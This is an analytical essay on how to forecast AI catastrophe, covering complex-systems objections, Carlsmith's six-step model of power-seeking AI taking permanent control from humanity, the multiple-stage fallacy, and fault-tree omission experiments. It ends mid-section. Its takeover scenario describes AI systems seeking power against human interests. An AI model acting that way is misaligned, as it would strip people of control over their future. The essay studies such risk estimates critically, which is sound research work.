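# Complexity and the forecasting of AI catastrophe

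## The claim and the terms it needs

Forecasters of AI catastrophe estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, up to extinction. Many use a simple risk model, in which they list a few causes, or a few steps that would have to happen in turn, give each a probability, and combine the probabilities while allowing for little or no interaction between the causes or steps. Writers from several disciplines object that AI is too entangled with other systems for this to work. They argue that the worst outcomes arise from the connections between AI and those systems, which a list of causes leaves out.

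Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that AI models, the processes that produce them and the settings in which people use them share the traits of complex systems such as insect colonies, cities and financial markets. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what side harms they will cause. They therefore want regulators to act early, adapt often and accept incomplete evidence.

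The preprint *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* identifies five properties of complex systems in AI. The first is nonlinear growth. The computing power that developers use to train AI models rose four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. The second is emergence. A model's error in training falls smoothly as the model gets bigger, but particular abilities can seem to arrive all at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, built much like its predecessors but larger, could pick up a new task from a few demonstrations. The third is feedback loops, in which a system's output returns as its input. An algorithm that estimates house prices, for example, influences what buyers pay, and those sales shape its next estimates. The fourth is cascades, in which one part's failure causes others to fail. These become possible because developers build many products on the same few general-purpose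 models, so a defect in one model can turn up in all the products built on it. The fifth is tail risks, meaning rare events with very large losses. If AI ran the waterworks that cool the data centres it runs on, a single fault could spread far beyond the plant.

These are not equally good evidence of complexity. Growth by a steady factor each year is among the easiest trends to extrapolate, so by itself it helps a forecaster. The AI-run waterworks are hypothetical. The real cascades cited involve power networks and financial markets, where the damage falls well short of a whole society, so the extension to catastrophe rests on analogy. Kolt and colleagues also accept that AI in closed settings, with few links to other systems, probably poses less severe risks. How far the diagnosis holds therefore depends on how connected a given system is.

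### What makes a system complex

They take their definition from the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, whose *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system complex when it is "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is then more than the sum of its parts, but Simon meant this only in a practical sense. Someone who knows the parts and the laws by which they interact still finds it "not a trivial matter" to work out what the whole will do. A person can believe that the parts determine what the whole does and still have to study the whole directly, because the calculation is too hard.

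Kolt and colleagues add to this modest definition the much stronger claim that complex systems are inherently unpredictable. That does not follow, because a system whose behavior is hard to infer from its parts can still be easy to predict from its record. People could predict the tides from experience long before anyone could derive them. Later theory supplies some of the missing support for the claim. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on the study of social systems, judges Simon's account significantly incomplete beside newer work on nonlinearity, where effects are out of proportion to causes, and on path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events. But the unpredictability then comes from these further properties, so a writer who claims that AI is unpredictable for this reason has to show that AI has them to the required degree.

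"Complex" also differs from "complicated". *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives a jet engine as an example of a complicated system. Few people understand all of it, but engineers can explain what it does from its components and the predictable relations between them. An economy is complex because its people and firms respond to one another, and patterns such as a boom or a panic can't be found in any one of them. Arnscheidt and colleagues call such patterns emergent, in the older sense of a property that the whole has and its parts lack. AI researchers often use the word more narrowly, for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow, so evidence for emergence in one sense is not necessarily evidence for it in the other.

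Much of this behaviour comes from feedback, which occurs when a system's state affects its own later state. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. A recommender system shows a viewer more of what the viewer has already chosen, the viewer's taste narrows, and the next recommendations narrow with it. Negative feedback damps a change, as a thermostat does. Either kind can have good or bad effects; negative feedback, for example, can keep a system in a bad state. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare a system to a ball on a landscape, which rolls back after a push if it is in a valley but keeps rolling if it is on a slope. Most systems of interest contain several feedbacks, and the balance between them can shift, sometimes abruptly. Forecasting is hardest near such a shift. Deep in a valley, a complex system may be easier to predict than its individual parts.

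### Two ways of studying existential risk

Gideon Futerman (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to effective altruists, contrasted simple and complex styles of research on existential risk. He used the term to mean the risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the disasters that go with them.

Researchers in the simple style divide the field into hazards such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They treat these as nearly independent, so that one happening barely changes the probability of another, and ask which is the largest. They use forecasts, toy models and causal chains that end in everyone's death. Researchers in the complex style regard the hazard as only one ingredient of risk. In Futerman's example of a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the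 exposure. He adds the response, which can itself go wrong. For example, a deadly pandemic might spread through international trade, and governments might cut transport to stop it. If the cuts combined with climate change to cause famines that neither would have caused alone, it would not be useful to ask which of these was "the" risk. Researchers in this style prefer foresight to forecasting, meaning that they write varied scenarios without assigning probabilities.

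Futerman called the simple approach incomplete rather than wrong, compared it to Newtonian physics, and granted that progress is far easier with it. He also noticed that AI does not fit neatly into his scheme. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster, involves a threshold and positive feedback, but the fear of one came from people who otherwise work in the simple style.

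Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* was one of Futerman's main examples of the simple style, replied in the comments. He wrote that everyone knows the truth is more complex than any model, and that added detail should improve accuracy enough to justify the loss of clarity and the risk of overfitting, which means tuning a model to accidents in the data. He would start simple, add complexity to fix a glaring fault, and wait for advocates of more complex methods to produce important results. In reply, Haydn Belfield cited a study of how island nations would cope with a range of disasters, which found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery. A ranking of hazards might well have missed this weakness, but the study's finding doesn't include the probability of a disaster that would expose it.

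### The argument in steps

Put together, the case against simple forecasts of AI catastrophe runs as follows.

1. AI and the institutions that use it form a complex system.
2. In such systems grave harm can arise from interactions that inspection of the parts does not reveal.
3. Losses in such systems are heavy-tailed: very large events are common enough to dominate the total or the average, so past losses say little about the largest.
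4. Simple risk models assume these features away.
5. So simple risk models mislead, and catastrophe is harder to anticipate.

Premise 1 has wide support among people who study complexity. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems. In *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a published discussion among researchers, one participant cites the sudden abilities of large language models as the best example of how AI follows the common laws of complex systems. The premise is safer for institutions than for AI, because it is widely accepted that markets and governments are complex in Simon's sense. AI inherits some of that complexity through its connections to them.

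Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a version of premise 2 at the scale of humanity. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a single abrupt event caused by advanced AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society across critical thresholds. An analyst who examined each disruption separately might find none of them alarming. The premise is only that such harm *can* arise, and it includes no estimate of how often.

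Premise 3's claim about heavy tails concerns how fast the frequency of losses falls as their size increases. Between the preprint and the journal article, Kolt and colleagues replaced "tail risks" with "catastrophic failures". This is a weaker claim, since a system can be capable of catastrophic failure without having a heavy tail, and premise 3 requires the heavy tail. Neither the preprint nor the journal article measures a distribution of losses from AI.

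For the crudest models, Premise 4 is true by definition. But leaving out an interaction damages a forecast only if the interaction is strong enough to matter over the period of the forecast, and Simon himself thought that it often is not. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, each room settles to an even temperature within hours, almost independently of the others, while the whole building takes days to even out. A simple model of one room is therefore a good model for a single afternoon. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost as if it were alone, and in the long run it depends on the others only through aggregates. He held that such systems are common in nature and in social life.

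To get from unpredictable interactions to an unpredictable catastrophe, the numbered argument needs an unstated premise, that *whether catastrophe happens depends on the details that nobody can predict*. In the building, an observer who cannot trace the heat from cubicle to cubicle can still say with confidence that the temperature will be the same everywhere in a week. Similarly, if nearly all paths lead to catastrophe, or nearly all lead to safety, complexity makes the path unpredictable but does not prevent a forecast of the outcome. The forecast fails if catastrophe is more like the question of which cubicle will be warmest at noon tomorrow. None of the five properties establishes which of these cases applies. Some critics go further than the numbered argument and hold that no refinement of risk models would help, a claim that depends even more heavily on this premise.

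### More risk, less predictability, a known error

Discussions of complexity often conflate three claims. The first is that complexity makes catastrophe more likely. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity leads to fragility, which can itself be a source of existential risk. The second is that complexity makes catastrophe harder to predict. Kolt and colleagues mainly argue this, and Futerman specified that he was also claiming this, not arguing directly from complexity to risk. The third, which writers imply more often than they argue for, is that complexity makes simple models err in a known direction, usually by underestimating the danger.

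Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose ten neighbouring children go to school in separate cars, and each car is independently late one morning in ten. On average, one child is late each morning.

Now suppose the parents replace the cars with a bus. It stops at ten houses, each stop delays everyone already on board, and it arrives after the bell every day. Linking the households has increased the harm but made it trivial to predict. A model that assigns probability one to the bus being late has no error.

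Suppose instead that the bus is quick enough to be late one morning in ten, as each car was. The average is still one late child a morning, but now either none or all ten children are late, so the count on any given day is harder to predict. A model that treats the children as independent still gets the average exactly right.

Suppose instead that the parents keep their cars but start phoning each other, so that a neighbour collects any child whose car won't start. Fewer children arrive late, and "nobody will be late" becomes a safe forecast. A model that treats the ten cars as separate now overestimates the harm.

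The last case has a counterpart at the scale of global catastrophe. Futerman studied what would happen if a nuclear war interrupted a programme of solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. He concluded that interacting hazards are not always worse than a single one. Stopping the programme suddenly would bring rapid warming, but he found it very unclear whether the two disasters together would be worse than the war alone. He thought it more likely that the geoengineering would slightly moderate the effects of the soot from the war.

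Futerman was less even-handed about evidence. In an exchange with John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change and existential risk, he said that claiming something will *not* contribute to existential risk requires more evidence than claiming it plausibly could. He suggested that this might be because his starting estimates were already low. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who follows this rule will raise estimates more readily than lower them. That comes close to assuming that the estimates are too low, and unpredictability alone does not justify that assumption. Halstead argued that if cascades give climate change even a 0.01 to 1 percentage point chance of ending civilisation, then mispriced water, bad housing rules and the drug war, whose measured costs are similar or larger, should carry comparable risks, and the sum would make doom almost certain. Futerman answered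 that all of these could contribute to systemic risk and that conventional economic analysis handles such risk badly. That may be so, but it does not establish how large the total risk is.

Even when the direction of a model's error is known, it depends on the question. In the quick bus example, the chance that all ten children are late is one in ten if they share the bus, but one in ten billion if they travel in ten independent cars. The chance that at least one child is late is still 10 percent with the bus, but 65 percent with the cars. The bus is a common cause, a single condition that makes several things fail together. A model that omits it puts the first probability far too low and the second far too high. Forecasts of AI catastrophe contain questions of both kinds. If the individual probabilities are held fixed, a common cause makes it more likely that every safeguard fails at once,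 and less likely that at least one of several separate dangers occurs.

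## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known simple risk model of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worried that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek it. He divided the scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

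1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy and persuasion: 65 percent.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80 percent.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look good enough to deploy: 40 percent.
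4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but did not revise the report's figures for the individual steps.

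He considered all these numbers tentative. Using low-end figures for every step gave a product of about 1 percent, and using high-end figures gave about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Why each step depends on the ones before it

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given* the first. The same rule holds exactly for six steps. The steps do not need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

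Step 4, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI, is more likely given steps 2 and 3 than it may seem on its own. Carlsmith wrote that the probability of serious failures goes up a lot if companies badly want these systems and the dangerous ones are much easier to build than the safe ones. He made a similar adjustment in his appendix, which compresses the argument into three steps at 65, 35 and 20 percent. He gave the middle step, the difficulty of building safe systems, 35 percent instead of 40 because the short version does not assume the strong incentives in step 2.

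Carlsmith's model allows any amount of dependence between its steps. This complicates the premise, used in the case against simple forecasts, that simple risk models assume interactions away. But the forecaster has to judge the dependence by imagining a world where the earlier steps have happened and asking what else would be different there. Forecasters who do this badly unintentionally assume something close to independence.

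Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability that all six occur is 0.8^6, or about 0.26.

Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In careless worlds, governments and companies handle new technology badly, and every step has a probability of 0.95. In careful worlds, every step has a probability of 0.65. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is should still give each step, taken alone, a probability of 0.8. But the probability that all six steps happen is 0.74 in a careless world and 0.08 in a careful one, which average to 0.41. A forecaster who assumed the steps were independent would get 0.26, which is more than a third too low.

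Multiplying probabilities still works here if the forecaster estimates each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. After the first step, the probability that the world is a careless one rises from 0.5 to 0.59, so the second step has a probability of 0.83. After five steps, the probability of a careless world is 0.87, and the last step has a probability of 0.91. The six probabilities are 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91, and their product is 0.41. They are all fairly close to 0.8, so a forecaster could easily miss every one of the corrections.

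Dependence between steps can also lower the product. Carlsmith gave step 5 only a 40 percent chance, partly because the trillion dollars of damage in step 4 might frighten the world into acting. If step 4 tends to provoke a response that prevents step 5, a forecaster who overlooks this will overestimate the chance of both.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks step-by-step estimates tend to go wrong in the same few ways. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation and replies to it. According to Yudkowsky, people often forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. Even when they remember, they adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing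 one. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. A motivated sceptic can therefore push it towards zero by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low, though a single win does not refute a 2 percent forecast. His most likely mistake was to treat the later stages as independent of the earlier ones, since a candidate who has outlasted most of his rivals has probably shown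 a strength that will help him again.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, nevertheless thinks it is right to split such predictions into stages. Outsiders really do have to get through a long campaign, and anyone who had ignored that would have overrated earlier candidates who led briefly, such as Herman Cain.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half. Six such steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5 percent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares feared that it reflected the format more than anything about AI.

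He also tried both versions on himself. With the three-step version, his probabilities were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. With the six-step version, he got 69 percent. These were quick guesses, rounded to the nearest five percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence. But it was in the direction he had predicted, even though he was watching for the effect.

Soares also objected that catastrophe has several routes, while a chain counts only one. Misaligned systems might be dangerous even if some clause of Carlsmith's six steps turned out false. For example, someone might deploy such a system by accident even if it did not look attractive to deploy. Soares suggested that *survival* might be the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community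 that takes the problem seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would conclude that humanity has a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but used them to show that a forecaster can make either outcome look unlikely by presenting it as the one that requires a series of conditions to hold.

Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or a competent one might need less than 20 years. This is a fair objection, and Soares had made the same one to the six steps. Carlsmith had already acknowledged that his estimate was a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. He did not think the routes it left out made up close to half of that risk.

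Carlsmith conceded more to the objection that the steps depend on each other. He told Soares he had been thinking of revising step 5 upward, because AI might often take over completely in worlds where it causes a trillion dollars of damage. Doubling the probability of that step to 80 percent would, by itself, raise his product to just over 10 percent.

### What a chain is good for

Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. The difficulty is in dividing an argument into the right number of separate uncertainties. If a hidden factor affects several steps, he thought, the forecaster should make it a premise of its own. In the example of careless and careful worlds, the forecaster would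 first estimate how likely each kind of world is, then work through the six steps once for each. This gives the correct answer, 0.41.

Listing the steps also lets critics dispute specific premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, so a reader who doubts one premise can find the relevant evidence. In the three-step version of the argument, Carlsmith gives the steps probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, while Soares gives them 85, 95 and 95. Their final estimates of 5 and 77 percent would not show on their own where the two disagree. They differ somewhat about when the technology will arrive, but most of the gap comes from how hard they think it is to build safe systems and whether they think unsafe ones would succeed in taking over.

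Kaufman made a more practical case. Businesses estimate how many visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get past each stage, and he said this works much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gave no figures. Even if he is right, a business can measure those shares, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's steps. The comparison is a reason to write the steps down, but it gives little reason to trust their estimated probabilities.

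### Spreading out the inputs

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, argues that people who multiply single best guesses for the probability of each step are likely to overestimate the danger. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI.

The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed human-level AI would be invented and excluded its deliberate misuse. Multiplying the typical answer for each step gave 18.7 percent. For each step, the author then drew one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The headline result was 1.6 percent, and about half of the simulated results were below 3 percent.

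The drop occurs because low answers reduce the product more than high answers can raise it. If one step has a probability of 10 percent, the product cannot exceed 10 percent, and a later step at 100 percent leaves it unchanged. This explanation is correct for the typical result of the simulation, but the average result behaves differently.

In a chain of two steps, each with a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25. If each 0.5 is replaced with an independent input that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, there are four equally likely products: 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The median falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the mean is still exactly 0.25. This is because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, whether there are two quantities or six. Spreading the inputs around the same means can therefore move the median of the product a long way without changing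 its mean.

The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean, an average found by multiplying *n* numbers together and taking the *n*th root. The author applied it to odds and converted the result back to a probability. Small values pull a geometric mean down much more than they pull down an ordinary average. The objection is that this is the wrong average for forecasting how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks that each of the four products above might be the true risk should expect a catastrophe one time in four, and should bet accordingly. In the essay's own results, about 5 percent of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50 percent or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6.

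The ordinary average of the simulated results was 9.65 percent. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers gives almost the same figure, 9.74 percent, as the rule predicts, so the uncertainty in the inputs did not lower the mean. The 18.7 percent was higher because the "typical" answers used to calculate it were also geometric means of odds, which were higher than the ordinary averages when most answers were high. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore came from changing the method of averaging, first within the steps and then across the results.

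The author borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that estimates imply many alien civilisations but astronomers see none. In that case, people really had overlooked the median. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be unsurprising. The puzzle arises because people confuse the average *number* of civilisations with the *probability* that there are any. A forecast of AI catastrophe is already about a probability, so it can't involve the same confusion.

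Some people defend the geometric mean of odds as a way to pool several experts' opinions, and the author insisted that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure. A funder might reasonably act differently if it knew that the risk was either 1 percent or 50 percent and that research could find out which. But a spread of survey answers does not establish this. One respondent might say 50 percent because she thinks the outcome depends on pure luck, while another might say it because he thinks the problem is either almost trivial or almost hopeless. Only the second respondent has in mind two possibilities that research could tell apart, but the survey records the same answer from both respondents.

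The sampling also treats the steps as independent. It can combine an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next, which removes any tendency for one person's answers to be high or low together. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that its method breaks down if the inputs are correlated, and the survey answers appear to have been. Three of the 42 respondents gave answers below 10 percent on three or more of the six steps, compared with an expected number of about 0.3 if low answers had fallen at random. Shuffling correlated answers can lower the mean as well as the median. In the two-step example, if the inputs are either both 0.1 or both 0.9, the mean product is 0.41, but shuffling them lowers it to 0.25.

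### Which way the error goes

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to underestimate the probability of catastrophe when something that makes one step likely also makes the others likely, and the forecaster has not allowed for this. The estimate also tends to be too low when other routes lead to the same outcome, or when the forecaster has split one uncertainty into several and given each a middling probability.

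Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to underestimate the probability of an outcome, but listing alternative routes to it tends to overestimate that probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ignoring dependence between the routes also makes the estimate too high. For example, a model that ignores the fact that children share a school bus will overestimate the chance that at least one of them is late.

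The final probability of a chain can also be too high, if one of its steps is much less likely than it sounds. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If the eruption were a step in a chain, Ed's estimate would make the final probability about 700 times too high. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own scenario, which felt to him like one very specific way that things could go. He suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

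The error from neglecting dependence is limited, because the chance that several things all happen cannot exceed the chance of the least likely of them. Even if Carlsmith had not conditioned his probabilities, and his six steps were as closely linked as possible, the right answer would be at most 40 percent. Soares's 77 percent therefore requires either substantial risk from routes outside the chain or a different view of the steps themselves, especially of how hard it is to build AI that does not seek power.

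## Pathways that nobody listed

Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that his six steps left out. Such an allowance is useful only if people can judge how much their lists leave out, and an experiment about cars suggests they do this badly.

### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how removing branches from a fault tree affects people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into categories, and engineers use it to estimate how often complex systems such as nuclear reactors will fail. The study used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

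The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to divide the delays among the branches of a tree. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, mischief and "all other problems". Some students saw a shorter tree, with only three of the named branches and "all other problems". The instructions for both trees warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

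Students who saw the full tree put 39 of the 100 delays under the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8 under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put 46.8 under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account of the experiment, reports that they put only 14 there. They had restored 6.2 of the missing 39 delays, or about 16 percent. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, restored about 28 percent.

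Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience restored about 41 percent on the first of the two shortened trees, compared with 16 percent for students. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems harsh given that difference, though only 29 mechanics took part. Another study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

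The "correct" figure of 46.8 came from other students' guesses, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that estimates depend on the list but not which list makes them more accurate. The answers also had to add up to 100, so people had to assign any delays they did not put under "all other problems" to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43. Forecasters of catastrophe do not have this constraint. A follow-up study came closer to their situation by asking how likely the car was to fail to start at all, and people who saw a shortened tree gave lower answers.

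Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Roughly, people may not think of causes they can't see (availability), may be unsure which causes belong in which category (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). The last explanation is somewhat plausible here because the original instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies". It would also apply to readers of a published model of AI risk. It would apply less to the model's author, who has no one else's list to trust but can still fail to think of a cause.

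Engineers have also missed pathways to failure in high-stakes systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which the designers had meant to be independent. A fault tree based on the design would have left out the fire and multiplied five small failure probabilities together.

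### When the argument itself may be wrong

A reader who can't name the missing routes can still ask how likely it is that the whole calculation is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of catastrophe *given* that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then

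P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is 0.999 × 10^-9, or just under one in a billion. The second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The total would hardly change if a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in ten billion.

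The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious errors because many flawed papers are never retracted, though they allow that the hard sciences may have fewer errors. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One safety argument for a particle collider had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

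Some of the errors they describe were omissions. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. More careful physicists might have caught this mistake. Lord Kelvin, by contrast, used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, and he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody could have listed because it had not yet been discovered.

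The second term dominates in the example only because the report's figure is so small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, notes that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. If there were a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5 percent was flawed, correcting for it could raise the estimate by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

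A flaw in Carlsmith's model may be much more likely than that. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong. If the probability of catastrophe in that case is 20 percent, the overall estimate rises from 5 to 12.5 percent. If it is 1 percent, the estimate falls to 3 percent. The possibility of a flawed model is therefore mainly a reason to distrust extreme estimates, and doesn't show that simple models of AI catastrophe give estimates that are too low. Ord and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one, because almost any alternative is less extreme.

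If a forecaster has the probabilities of the listed routes to catastrophe right, an unlisted route can only add to the total probability. But the forecaster may also have overlooked ways people would stop a disaster, in which case the probabilities of the listed routes are too high.

### Where the other probability could come from

The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is flawed. The example's figure of one in a thousand was only illustrative. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so learning that a safety argument is wrong does not make disaster likely.

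This became a practical problem when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. If the argument for that figure had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 10^-37 to keep the total below 10^-40. That would require extraordinary confidence that the collider was safe even if the physicists' argument was wrong.

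One way to estimate P(X|not A) is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and a colleague did this in their safety analysis of the collider. They first argued, from several physical theories, that any black hole would decay quickly. If it didn't, there would still be evidence of safety from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions with the Earth and have not destroyed it. That evidence would fail only if stable black holes could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics suggests they can't. In case they could, Mangano and his colleague used the survival of dense stars to show that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly do not exist. Each argument helps to estimate the danger if the previous one fails, but the arguments need to be independent, because a shared mistake would defeat them all.

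Another source is the record of how often similar things have failed, which includes failures by routes that nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues reported that about 1 in 300 dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. An engineer whose fault tree gives a new dam a one in a million chance of failing could use something like 1 in 300 for the case where the tree is wrong. If a failure would kill everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so a record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Ord and colleagues describe another collider that ran for five years before anyone noticed that its safety argument had overlooked this problem, though the corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

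Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a large set of comparable cases nor a well-tested theory, so they have to use judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends this on the ground that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a rough number when a decision can't wait, but it gives no reason to think the number is accurate. If the same experts supplied P(X|A), they may well repeat the same mistakes.

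The possibility of unknown routes to catastrophe also does not justify fearing everything. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some unforeseen way. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is less useful for AI, because people have described plausible ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

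### Making the list longer

Some AI risk modelers respond by making their models more detailed and using data where they can. The fault-tree experiment gives this approach some support, since people don't fill in missing branches on their own. The most elaborate recent attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. It estimates how much AI increases annual financial losses from cyberattacks, which are a serious harm but well short of catastrophe for a whole society.

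They first combined types of attacker, target and method, then chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and discarded those that seemed unrealistic, that duplicated others or that AI seemed unlikely to affect.

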